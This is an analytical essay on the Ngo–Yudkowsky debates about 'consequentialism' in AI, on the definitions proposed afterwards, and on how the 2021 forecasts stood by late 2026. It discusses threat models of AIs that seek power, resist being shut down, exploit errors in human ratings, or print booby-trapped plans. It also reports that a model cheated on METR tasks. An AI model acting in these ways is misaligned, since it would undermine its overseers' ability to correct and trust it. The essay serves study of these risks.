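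| 2. Either outcome takes world-changing plans, and the simplest way to get them is consequentialist reasoning. | None | Rejects it for saving the world: less capable or less agentic AIs might do enough | Accepts it |
| 3. Training selects for such reasoning without fixing its goals, and most goals lead an AI to seek survival and power, so catastrophe follows by default. | Added "by default" | Doubts it for AIs that make no long-term plans in the real world | Rejects the conclusion: the goals may well turn out good enough without much special effort |
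| 4. No method anyone has suggested prevents this. | None | Rejects it: AIs that only state plans, reason under constraints or aim to defer to people might be safe | Rejects it: such methods may hold until an AI can perform a pivotal act |

Shah's second premise changes what "consequentialist" describes. Yudkowsky applied the word to plans selected for their results. Shah described how a reasoner finds such plans, by forecasting, looking for obstacles and searching for ways around them, and added that people will build this kind of reasoner first because it is the simplest. Yudkowsky objected to several other phrases in Shah's paraphrase but not to this one. The paraphrase improves on the original in one respect, by making the step from the plan to the planner an explicit prediction.

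Shah expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that people will build AIs that reason this way. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly over what those AIs would be trying to achieve, so he was not simply repeating Ngo's objections.

Yudkowsky's largest correction was to how Shah's draft presented his reply to Ngo. In the draft, Yudkowsky considers it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans, because it would probably never get good enough. Yudkowsky objected that the idea was "just not plausible", because such research is lethally powerful work however an AI does it. In the published text, he replies that any AI that helps enough to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous, which is a stronger claim. Shah had taken "plausible" from Yudkowsky's remark in September that a narrow nanoengineer was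 one of the more plausible miracles.

Ngo asked Shah to replace the term "narrow AI" because Ngo also meant AGIs that can answer questions but can't destroy the world. Yudkowsky disliked a clause saying that a plan can be dangerous even if no "agent" wants its goal. He said he would tell anyone stuck on the word "agent" to stop using it, and Shah deleted the clause.

The same newsletter covers the takeoff debate. Shah thought Christiano and Yudkowsky were mostly talking past each other. He listed five ideas behind one view and four behind the other, and believed all nine to some degree. If all nine are compatible, the list leaves out what the two men disagreed about, and Shah supposed that they had not yet made it explicit. Cotra had come closer to identifying it by asking how long the first self-improving AI would need.

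### Misunderstandings cleared up in November

Shah and Yudkowsky also talked in the chat on 6, 7 and 13 November. Yudkowsky complained that optimists stay abstract, so that "AI that helps with alignment" can mean a brilliant machine when they want it to be powerful and a literature search when they want it to be safe. Shah replied that an AI might, for example, label the parts of a neural network in words people understand, rewrite the network as readable code or look for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky said people had always planned to try such things. He expected that better tools would reveal that an AI was planning to kill its makers but would not give them a way to change its mind. Shah accepted the distinction and said it had not turned out to be the crux.

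A more serious misunderstanding was about the claim that the plan itself is dangerous. Shah had taken this to mean that any plan capable of producing nanomachines is dangerous, whoever wrote it. He asked whether Yudkowsky or Soares, if they were intelligent enough, could write a plan that helped aliens improve their world while leaving the aliens in control. Both said they could, though they would not want to. Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner. He now took the original claim to mean that reading a plan adds no safety, because a hostile superintelligence would choose a plan that looks convincing.

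Soares told Shah that the problem would be mostly solved if he were granted a powerful optimizer that only produced plans for reaching a given goal corrigibly. He thought the hard part was aiming the optimizer. This qualifies the claim in his September notes that a sufficiently reliable plan is frightening no matter what wrote it. It means the planner's aims matter, as Ngo's definition of 10 September had implied.

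Shah and Yudkowsky also cleared up a difference in how they used "corrigibility". Shah had been using it for an AI that learns what people want. Yudkowsky, who had originated the concept, meant properties that keep an AI from wanting to kill its makers after they have built it slightly wrong. Shah had also thought that Yudkowsky considered learning a goal from people incompatible with expected utility. Yudkowsky said the two were compatible and that he had proposed such a design in 2001. Shah then tried to state what the MIRI side still thought was hard, which was that programmers cannot train an AI directly on what people would ultimately want, and that even if they could, the AI might learn something that matched this only during training. Soares called the attempt "passable".

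Shah also asked whether "expected utility maximization", "plans that lase" and "simple and useful patterns of optimization" meant different things. Soares said they were basically equivalent, and that the longer phrases existed because people kept misunderstanding the shorter ones.

Shah still wanted to know why an AI's abilities would serve a misaligned goal. He said he was often told that deep patterns would lead an AI with a misaligned goal to kill people in its way. That answer is circular because it assumes the goal he was asking about. Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, but he later returned to the question and gave two kinds of reason.

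The first argument was the one from human evolution that Yudkowsky had already made to Ngo, that training on an exact target produces aims that match it only in familiar conditions. The second was that people cannot show an AI the real target. Human ratings contain systematic errors, so an AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn to exploit those errors. In the same way, a cook whose customers rate meals from photographs might find that the best way to improve the ratings is to take better photographs.

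These reasons support the third premise independently of the definition of consequentialism. Shah had already answered some of them. He thought an AGI would understand human concepts before anyone trained it to act on them, so training might connect it to the right ones closely enough. He also thought that people helped by AI might supervise another AI well. He usually agreed with Yudkowsky about what it would take to guarantee safety, but did not see why doing without a guarantee meant near-certain death.

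They also disagreed about what AIs trained only on text could learn. Yudkowsky doubted that a GPT-5 trained on text and human ratings would ever find the deep patterns science requires. He expected that a successor to MuZero that kept learning from varied experience would end the world first. Shah agreed that the text-only system would probably be slower, but thought it would eventually find those patterns.

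### "Main argument" and "by default"

Shah's draft had also called the argument Yudkowsky's "main" one, and Yudkowsky objected, as he had to Ngo's write-up of 10 September. He had explained why to Ngo on 8 September, saying that he had one view of intelligence and argued about whichever part of it people were stuck on. In 2008 Hanson was stuck on how AI abilities would grow, and later others got stuck on consequentialism. Yudkowsky said that if Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had been running the effective altruism movement, he would have been explaining something else.

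The complaint is fair, but Shah reasonably asked whether this was Yudkowsky's main argument in words adapted to Ngo, or one of several independent arguments, in which case refuting it would hardly matter. The published emails contain no answer, and the newsletter just calls it Yudkowsky's argument in that dialogue. A reader who finds a flaw in the argument therefore cannot tell how much Yudkowsky's forecast should change.

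Yudkowsky corrected claims of necessity just as regularly. When Ngo wrote in September that an AI able to solve hard tasks "will need" a general search, Yudkowsky replied that very little is necessary across all possible designs. He was talking about the first AGI people become able to build. In November he objected to Shah's statement that catastrophe follows "unless we find a way to constrain the goals", and suggested "by default" instead. Ngo remarked that whenever he said "so you think X is impossible", Yudkowsky answered that it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that it was hard to do correctly on the first try, when failure is fatal.

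Saying that AGI is dangerous "by default" means that it will cause disaster unless someone prevents it. Yudkowsky's forecast therefore also needed a claim about whether people would prevent it, and he said that no known method would work and that people would handle the danger badly. "By default" made his claim narrower without making disaster less likely in his view, but it changed what counts as an objection. Describing a safe design refutes the claim that AGI must be dangerous, but to refute the "by default" claim, a critic has to show that people are likely to build the safe design first.

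Nobody in the logs reported changing a forecast after one of these corrections, and facts had more effect. After Shulman pointed out that advanced chips depend on a single supply chain running through ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, Yudkowsky thought that controlling AI chips might take cooperation on the scale of the First World War instead of the Second. On 12 November Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard coordination would be.

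## Clarifications proposed outside the conversations, and what the participants said later

Readers began proposing their own definitions of consequentialism within weeks of the first transcript. The two planners from the cave example, which only print plans, are a good test of these definitions. The route planner prints the way out of whatever cave somebody describes, and the message planner prints whichever message will get the caver out, whether or not it is true. Ngo would call only the message planner a consequentialist, while in Yudkowsky's sense both produce consequentialist output.

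### What an agent's preferences are about

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, used "consequentialism" for preferences over future states. An agent with such preferences chooses a course of action by how the world will be once that course is finished, and usually long afterwards. With any other kind of preference, the choice can also depend on what happens along the way. For example, a hiker who only wants to be on the summit at noon would gladly take a helicopter, but one who wants to climb the mountain would not.

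The route planner ranks routes by where they end, but it doesn't choose what to print by what the world will be like afterward. It is therefore not a consequentialist in Byrnes's sense, while the message planner is. Ngo's definition classifies these two machines the same way. The definitions differ on a third machine, which predicts the effects of its messages and gives weight both to the caver getting out and to the caver staying in charge of the decision. Under Ngo's definition, it belongs in the same class as the message planner, but Byrnes would call it only partly consequentialist.

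Byrnes wanted a machine like this because he doubted that preferences purely over future states could ever be corrigible. An AI that wants humans to end up in control could seize power now and hand it back later, but one that wants humans to remain in control could not. He sketched a paperclip maker that rates every plan on how well it fits two ideas, ending up with many paperclips and humans remaining in control, and picks a plan that does well on both. A plan to disable the machine's off switch would rate terribly on the second. Soares had said that a plan that gives way only to human correction is a very unnatural sort of object. Byrnes replied, in effect, that people have mixed preferences of this kind and still invented rocket engines.

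Which plan the AI chooses depends on how it combines the two ratings. Suppose it averages two scores between 0 and 1. A plan to seize every factory gets 1 for paperclips and 0 for control, an average of 0.5, and loses to a modest plan that gets 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.75. But if the paperclip score has no upper limit and the seizure gets 600, its average is 300 and it wins. In 2025, a critic put the general problem to Byrnes: an AI that gives human control enough weight to be safe may be useless, but with less weight, a powerful optimizer may find plans that score well and that nobody wanted. The critic asked him to state the rule for combining the ratings mathematically, even if only for a toy world.

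Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalize such concepts, but that people plan around "going to the football game" without being able to formalize that either. He said he had been rebutting the claim that this line of research was doomed, not offering a finished design, and that he had become somewhat more sceptical of it himself. His defence is fair, but it only partly answers Soares's challenge, because the difficulty was always in specifying the exception.

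Another commenter objected to the definition itself, arguing that preferences about a whole history are still preferences about what happens in the physical world and are therefore "the purest form of consequentialism". He cited the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who studied which goals give agents a reason to seek power. If every possible record of an agent's actions and observations has a random value between 0 and 1, the best behaviour tends to look like random twitching, and there is no general incentive to seek power. The commenter said that if the preferences are about how the world unfolds rather than the agent's own actions, the incentive is even stronger than for preferences over states. Byrnes's "other kinds of preference" therefore include some that are harmless and some that may be more dangerous than the kind he wanted to avoid.

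The same commenter thought an off switch involves a counterfactual, a fact about what would happen if people tried to use it. Byrnes suggested an AI that likes it best if nobody presses the switch, less if somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and least if somebody presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter pointed out that this AI would have a reason to stop people from pressing the switch.

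### Tools and agents

In early 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the first Ngo debate for a wider audience. He wrote that both sides were using "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like". He connected the debate to an older contrast, associated with the researcher Eric Drexler, between tool AIs, which do one job such as playing chess, and agent AIs, which make plans to achieve goals.

Alexander's gloss fits Ngo's use of the word fairly well, but not that of Yudkowsky, who had applied it to natural selection and to a mindless time machine. The gloss classes the route planner as a tool, so a reader who relied on it would be baffled by Yudkowsky's remark about "nonwet water."

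Alexander's explanation of the argument was better than his definition. He imagined a GPT that is infinitely good at continuing text. Somebody could give it the opening of a paper that solves alignment and read the rest, but could also ask it to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence does in our present situation. To continue the story perfectly, the GPT would need an accurate model of such an AI, and connecting that model to the outside world would make it dangerous. Alexander took this to be what Yudkowsky meant by one line of code.

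He thought people might never make the connection, and he considered this situation less bad than many others because the AI is not trying to make the connection either. He worried that training, which rewards whatever scores well, might make it by accident if an agent scored better than a tool. The argument then depends on a prediction about training, as Ngo and Yudkowsky's had come to on 8 September. Alexander had once found the case for tool AI convincing, and he wrote that Yudkowsky's reply had "unconvinced" him. But he could not tell whether the chance of a tool turning into an agent was 50% or 99%.

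Yudkowsky answered him with a rule of thumb. If a careful pessimist thinks a safety measure has a 99% chance of working, the real chance is perhaps 50%. If an optimist gives it 60%, the real chance is below 1%. This is a claim about how badly people judge safety plans, not about tools or agents.

Some readers of the first transcript had the same difficulty as Alexander. One accepted that somebody would eventually run a plan-writing AI carelessly, but did not see why nobody could run one safely. The replies described three different dangers. The AI might print a booby trap that looks like a plan for nanomachines. It might break out of its computer while working on the plan. Or it might print a genuine plan for what people asked for, when they had failed to ask for what they wanted. A route planner would not set the booby trap, since it doesn't choose its output for the effect on the reader,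 but the danger of a badly worded request still fully applies to it.

The reader then asked why good behaviour should generalize less well than ability. If rewarding competent answers that people can understand also leads to competent answers that they can't, why wouldn't rewarding well-meant answers work the same way? A commenter replied that almost any complicated long-term reward encourages competence, while very few rewards encourage exactly the right values. The reader came to agree after considering that people who gain a great deal of power often turn against the values their society taught them. He could not think of natural counterexamples.

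### "Confusingly pervasive" consequentialism

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked what to call the idea that consequentialism is "confusingly pervasive" in capable systems. He defined a consequentialist as something that thinks, predicts and plans, "and, if possible, acts", to bring about particular consequences. The route planner arguably qualifies because acting is optional, but an outcome pump does not because it doesn't think or predict. This makes his definition wider than Ngo's and narrower than the one Yudkowsky had used in the debates.

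It is close to a definition Yudkowsky had written years earlier in a reference article, where he said that consequentialist reasoning "selects policies on the basis of their predicted consequences". Readers who knew that article would have had good reason to think the word described a way of thinking.

Somebody suggested "goal-directed" as a better name. A researcher who spent a lot of time with alignment people outside the LessWrong community said that many of them would object to the word "consequentialism", but that if everybody stopped using it there would be broad agreement, at least among those working on AGI. He also doubted that thoughtful researchers were making the mistake Arnold had in mind, of taking too little account of optimizers that training might create inside a network. He thought most of them were uncertain about such optimizers, not confident that Yudkowsky was wrong.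 Dropping the word, as Chalmers's test requires, left the question of how likely training is to produce a goal-pursuing system that nobody asked for.

In a later attempt at a definition, *Consequentialists* describes "Eliezer-consequentialism" as the way some physical structures steadily accumulate patterns in the world, including patterns that give them influence over others. A company that keeps adding customers, patents and cash might be an example. Neither planner accumulates anything if it starts afresh with each question, so this definition would exclude even the message planner, which both Ngo and Yudkowsky would have included.

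### The blender and the apples

Yudkowsky gave his clearest test of consequentialism in a 2022 conversation with Alexander, which they published in 2023. He had said that GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, was far less consequentialist than a human. This puzzled Alexander, because GPT-2 very consistently pursues the single goal of imitating text.

Yudkowsky answered that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. But suppose it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, used the electrical sockets to burn open the door of the food store, and blended the apples inside. If it did this in several houses, he would say it probably had "some consequentialism-nature in it", because it would have reached much the same outcome from different starting points, which is improbable unless something is steering toward it. As far as anybody knew, GPT-2 did nothing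 like that. He added that the process that trained GPT-2 was "sort of consequentialist".

In this conversation he described whole systems as consequentialist to different degrees and about different subjects. He said AlphaGo and its relatives are more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because searching through possible moves is a large part of how they work. But AlphaGo is consequentialist only about Go, and nothing about Go would lead it to improve itself. He thought a program that played about as well by brute-force search on an impossibly powerful computer would be more purely consequentialist about Go.

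The route planner passes the blender test, since it finds the way out of any cave described to it. It is a narrow consequentialist, like AlphaGo. A stored table with one route does not pass, because it prints the same directions for every cave. So Yudkowsky still applied the word "consequentialist" to systems differently from Ngo, but he could now explain simply why some consequentialists are fairly safe.

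Alexander also asked what would happen to an AI trained to collect achievements in the video game Minecraft. Would it pursue them like a laser, or develop a jumble of drives for food, tools and so on, as evolution gave humans? For a system that could only play Minecraft, Yudkowsky expected training to remove any drive that noticeably got in the way of the achievements. For a general AI, he listed conditions under which people could "possibly get away with" this kind of training:

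- the situations it meets later are exactly like those in training;
- nothing it does in training can kill its operators or break the larger system;
- the reward captures everything its makers want;
- it does not go above human-level general intelligence.

He said alignment is hard because no known task that could save the world fits this description. In 2021 he had told Ngo that Ngo's proposal to train AIs on bounded tasks depended entirely on the bounds, and the list spells out those bounds.

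Alexander's first question had been about honesty. Parents punish children for stealing, and most children grow up averse to stealing itself, not just to getting caught. He asked why an AI wouldn't do the same. Yudkowsky compared this to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold triggers the change, but only in a species that already has the machinery for it. He estimated that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, that 90% of it is junk, and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes for the brain's wiring, including whatever evolved to make some moral lessons easy for children to learn. Training a huge network by small adjustments is a very different process, and he saw no reason for it to produce the same machinery.

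Alexander realized he had been confusing what evolution learns with what a child learns, and said he would have to rethink the subject. The argument is about which goals an AI acquires, so its importance doesn't depend on the term "consequentialism".

### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

By 2023 chatbots were answering questions for millions of people without any obvious ambitions of their own, and critics asked when the people who had expected AI systems to be agents would change their minds. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied that these systems were also still poor at long, novel projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their lack of obvious ambitions.

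Soares defined "wants" without mentioning consequentialism. An AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from a wide range of starting situations and despite many obstacles. He made no claim about feelings or anything else inside the machine, and he repeated Yudkowsky's blender example to illustrate this. He argued that an AI that completes long projects must be good at removing obstacles and returning to its target, because real-world events keep interfering with such projects. He considered this almost tautological. He added that the target need not be the one its makers trained it on or asked for. People trying to shut the AI down would be another obstacle to reaching that target.

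Christiano disagreed. Someone can ask a language model how to get X and receive advice that accounts for the obstacles, then ask about Y and receive equally good advice. If such a system wants X, its users can change what it wants by typing a different question. He said that arguments for AI risk depend on AI systems having wants that people cannot control or test for, and that moving from one meaning of "want" to the other looked like "sleight of hand".

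One of Soares's defenders agreed that the definition should not assume people cannot control what an AI wants. He preferred to say that ability at long tasks goes together with wanting, and then ask separately how well people will be able to see and control what the AI wants. That change is sensible, but it means Soares's near-tautology shows much less than his warning about shutdown requires.

A route planner that prints its directions once can't correct for a wrong turning by the caver. But if the caver reports the new position after every fork and asks for directions again, the two together will reach the exit despite many mistakes, so the pair wants the exit in Soares's sense. The planner by itself isn't tied to that exit, and will help with a different cave the next day. Another commenter described this as a choice of whether to draw the box around the language model or around the whole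 arrangement that uses it.

Soares had argued elsewhere that people would have to keep asking, because real projects are too unpredictable for anyone to write the full plan in advance. A programme of 12 experiments with ten possible results each has a trillion possible histories, and a scientist may need to rethink the whole subject after any one experiment. He concluded that a machine asked for a complete plan could respond in only four ways. It could report that it found no plan, or run out of time and memory. It could print a plan that includes running a reasoning system along the way. Or it could require a stream of observations and return one action at a time, and its users would mostly not understand those actions. The first two responses are useless, and the other two leave people relying on a running reasoning system that they have to align.

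This improves on Yudkowsky's point about the single line of code, because it explains why somebody would have to add the line. It still doesn't show that the reasoner would want the final result. A commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of an AI's work by how much it seems to help. An AI trained this way might want good ratings, or something else, rather than the project's outcome. It might also be less effective than one trained on the final result, though he thought the size of that loss was an open question. He also thought that training on results that take months to arrive would be very expensive.

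Christiano accepted that more powerful AIs would be more likely to want things in Soares's sense, but for a different reason. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it. He asked Soares for a task that AI could not do before it had wants. A defender offered an example that Soares had given in another discussion, in which developers would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. The model would have to come up with the kind of indirect answer that alignment researchers later proposed, such as working out what people would want if they knew more. Another commenter predicted that AIs would write books with foreshadowing without having general goals. So the two sides still expected different things when using the same definition.

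When LessWrong reviewed the posts of 2023, Byrnes voted against including Soares's. He agreed with its main point, which he restated in his own terms. Worried people are relieved that AIs do not pursue long-term goals on their own, but investors see this as a problem to fix, and fixing it would remove the reason for relief. He thought the post ignored well-known ways to avoid the danger. An AI could want to act with integrity as well as to finish a project. Its makers could design its wants so that they do not lead it to turn against people in new situations. Or people could decline to build such AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares still described AIs as wanting things in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter titled "Learning to Want".

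### Ngo's route to consequentialist agents

In a comment on the transcript of 14 September, Ngo said that when he had a few spare days he might write up his own best understanding of consequentialism, hoping a new angle would help. His later work mostly used terms other than "consequentialism". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a paper he first released in 2022, warns that AIs may learn misaligned "internally-represented goals" and seek power to achieve them.

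Ngo came closer to Yudkowsky's subject when he criticized shard theory, which holds that a trained mind consists of many learned "shards", each active in particular circumstances. A baby, for example, first learns to grab juice it can see, and then to turn round for juice it remembers. Ngo complained that the theory's supporters were so keen to rebut the picture of a rational utility maximizer that they missed the most interesting question, which was how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He wanted to study a gradual range from simple habits to agents, with larger combinations of shards becoming more goal-directed.

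Ngo called one such process value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. For example, someone who starts out caring about the people nearby may become a utilitarian who tries to maximize everyone's welfare. He described the part of a person that does this as "highly-consequentialist".

This is closer to Yudkowsky's account of the cat's brain than to the six separate traits in Ngo's 2020 report. But Yudkowsky emphasized the simple structure the pieces share, whereas Ngo was interested in how such a structure develops, which allows for minds in which it has only partly developed.

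In 2025 Ngo gave the name "coalitional agency" to the idea that an agent is a coalition of smaller agents. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he believes the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. If that is right, a planner and the pair of a planner and a caver can differ in whether they are agents.

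### A dispute in 2025 about what Yudkowsky had meant

Careful readers still disagreed about Yudkowsky's definition in 2025. Byrnes wrote that year that Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect a superintelligence to be a pure consequentialist, at least as a strong default, and two readers told Byrnes he had misunderstood.

One reader cited Yudkowsky's own essay on coherent decisions, which discusses people who pay for a feeling of certainty while they make a choice. Wanting that feeling is a preference about what happens along the way. Yudkowsky says that valuing it isn't mathematically improper, but that it may not be worth much when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. The other reader said Yudkowsky had in mind preferences over the whole course of the world, and proposed that Byrnes call his own concept "farfuturepumping".

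Byrnes declined to coin a new word, but he added a caveat to the article and later deleted the claim about Yudkowsky. He still suspected that Yudkowsky would answer any direct question about utility functions correctly but had not fully worked the answer into the rest of his thinking.

The exchange also produced an argument that did not depend on what Yudkowsky had meant. An AI that wants more human lives will build successors that want the same, because that leads to more lives, but an AI that merely refuses to commit murder itself has no such reason to pass the refusal on. If so, preferences about outcomes will tend to outlast personal rules as AIs redesign themselves. Byrnes answered that an AI can want the world to always have some property, such as humans being in control, and that it would pass this preference on even though it is not just about the distant future.

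Byrnes and the reader who had cited the essay found that they both expected advanced AI systems to have a mixture of preferences. They disagreed only about what a third person believed. The other reader was less satisfied and wanted Byrnes to say exactly how an AI would trade one preference against another.

### Whether anyone adopted another's definition

Here is how the proposals classify the two planners:

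| Proposed by | What qualifies | Route planner | Message planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Choosing by the state of the world afterwards | No | Yes |
| Alexander | Being agent-like | No | Yes |
| Arnold | Thinking, predicting and planning to bring about consequences | Arguably | Yes |
| Yudkowsky (2022) | Reaching similar destinations from different starting points | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| Soares (2023) | Causing an outcome despite varied starts and obstacles | Only together with a user who keeps asking | Yes |

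The debaters never agreed on a definition of consequentialism, and none adopted another's. They came closest to a common term with Soares's "wanting", which Christiano was willing to use, though he denied that it supported Soares's conclusion. Soares made this possible by choosing a new word and defining it precisely.

The participants changed their vocabulary more than their positions. Yudkowsky at first talked mainly about outputs and the work of finding them, and later rated whole systems as more or less consequentialist. Ngo began with a list of traits and later gave an account of how goal-directed agents might form. Neither described this as a concession to the other. In his June 2022 essay, Christiano set out where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky on the substance, but he did not settle what "consequentialism" means. As of December 2026, none of Ngo, Christiano, Shah and Yudkowsky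 appears to have said in a published retrospective how much of the argument over consequentialism was about words.

The participants' comments on the debates were brief. When a commenter praised Ngo's patience, Yudkowsky agreed and said Ngo was in many ways "an innocent bystander", because much of what Yudkowsky had told him was aimed mainly at other people. Ngo replied that he didn't mind, and that he shared many of Yudkowsky's frustrations, including the feeling that most alignment research misses the point.

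Somebody who had helped to edit the first transcript later changed his mind. In a review on the forum, he called it perhaps the best of the dialogues and said he agreed with Yudkowsky's and Soares's arguments. He regretted spending about two years building up a field that he thought could not take those arguments seriously because its jobs and funding depended on their being false, and he counted this among the biggest mistakes of his life. He would have liked the next dialogue to be a discussion of what to do next between people who already accepted the arguments, such as Yudkowsky and Wentworth.

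## How the 2021 forecasts stood by December 2026

Ngo and Yudkowsky never agreed on what a consequentialist is, but in 2021 both made claims about kinds of AI that have since been built. Few of these claims came with a date or a probability, so hardly any have turned out simply true or false. We can still ask whether events since then were more likely on Ngo's view or on Yudkowsky's.

### The Riemann hypothesis

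Ngo had expected that an AI could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about the outside world. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

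A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that both the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without error.

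Other results had led up to this one. In August, Anthropic said a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Both problems were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

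The proof alone is consistent with both men's views. Yudkowsky had also allowed that a superhuman theorem prover might not be agentic, and even that an AI might prove this particular conjecture.

How Claude and Alpöge found the proof is more informative. Yudkowsky had allowed only for a shallow prover, while Ngo had in mind one that understood mathematics more deeply than people do. In Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude sounds more like Ngo's system. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting. He guided the work to the corresponding real setting, where Claude "far outpaced" him. He singled out Claude's suggestion to chain together √X copies of a standard construction when dealing with a sum of length X (a thousand copies for a sum over a million numbers). He thought this one line would astonish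 other mathematicians.

This is one enthusiastic collaborator's description, and nobody has defined "deep" precisely enough to measure it. Still, a proof whose ideas astonished an expert is hard to describe as a collection of memorized patterns, so the evidence favours Ngo on this point.

As Ngo had expected, nobody needed to give Claude ambitions of its own to get the proof. But he had pictured a mind that might understand nothing except mathematics, and Claude also writes software and holds conversations. Its success is therefore no evidence that a narrow system could produce such a proof.

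The news alarmed Yudkowsky. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that might reach it. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

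In 2021 he had said it was no coincidence that an AI could prove this conjecture safely, since a proof could not have a pivotal effect. That is compatible with his 2026 warning, because a dangerous ability can produce a harmless theorem. But the shallow prover he had allowed for would have been little cause for alarm, because memorized proof patterns carry over to hardly anything else. His warning depends on his other 2021 argument, that real problem-solving ability carries over between domains.

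### "Stack More Layers alone"

GPT-3 learned by predicting text, and in 2021 many people expected larger versions of it to keep improving. Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers alone" would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether he was right depends on whether that model counts as a true AGI and, if it does, whether stacking more layers was enough to produce it.

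OpenAI and its competitors still begin by training a large network on text. They then use reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics. Current models also reason at length before they answer, and giving them more time often helps. This makes them resemble MuZero, whose adjustable search Yudkowsky had contrasted with GPT-3.

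So GPT-6.2 did not come from adding layers alone. It is harder to say whether it is a true AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. Someone who gives more weight to the Riemann hypothesis than to office work might still call such systems AGI.

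Yudkowsky's forecast was right whether or not current models count as true AGIs, because reinforcement learning was part of their training. It could have failed only if a company had reached AGI by enlarging a text predictor and doing nothing else, and the leading companies stopped relying on that method. The forecast ruled out so little that it hardly distinguishes him from Ngo, who had never said that more layers would be enough to reach AGI.

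The participants disagreed more clearly about what would come after text prediction. Yudkowsky had expected a successor to MuZero to find the deep patterns before a GPT did. Developers instead combined the two approaches by giving a descendant of GPT some of the training MuZero had. Neither man had described that combination as the likely path.

Ngo had also expected reinforcement learning on open-ended goals to be a long way off, while Yudkowsky doubted that building environments for it would cause much delay. Yudkowsky was more accurate about tasks a computer can mark, since reinforcement learning on these became a standard part of training within about three years. But Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new direction for research. Ngo had pointed to slow feedback in 2021, and it is still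 a difficulty.

### How long an agent can keep going

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the closest thing to a test of Ngo's idea of a forgetful agent, one that loses track of its work after a week or a month. Barnes, who took part in the 2021 conversations, works there.

METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, though it may need far less time itself. The time horizon therefore depends on the difficulty of long tasks as much as on the model's memory.

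In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The writer had just forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test such a model.

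Measurement became harder after that. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, the horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the tasks on which the model had cheated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

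Some critics think these numbers overstate what the models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use in their own research. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a test, with unclear instructions and no automatic marking. Time horizons on that work have also grown more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

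Ngo correctly predicted systems that could reason powerfully over short tasks but not manage long ones. Every model METR has tested fits that description to some extent. But this stage may not last long. At a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon would grow from an eight-hour day to a working month of about 170 hours in roughly 13 months. With Naam's figures, it would take longer. Companies are competing to lengthen the horizon, as Ngo also predicted, rather than holding it down as a precaution.

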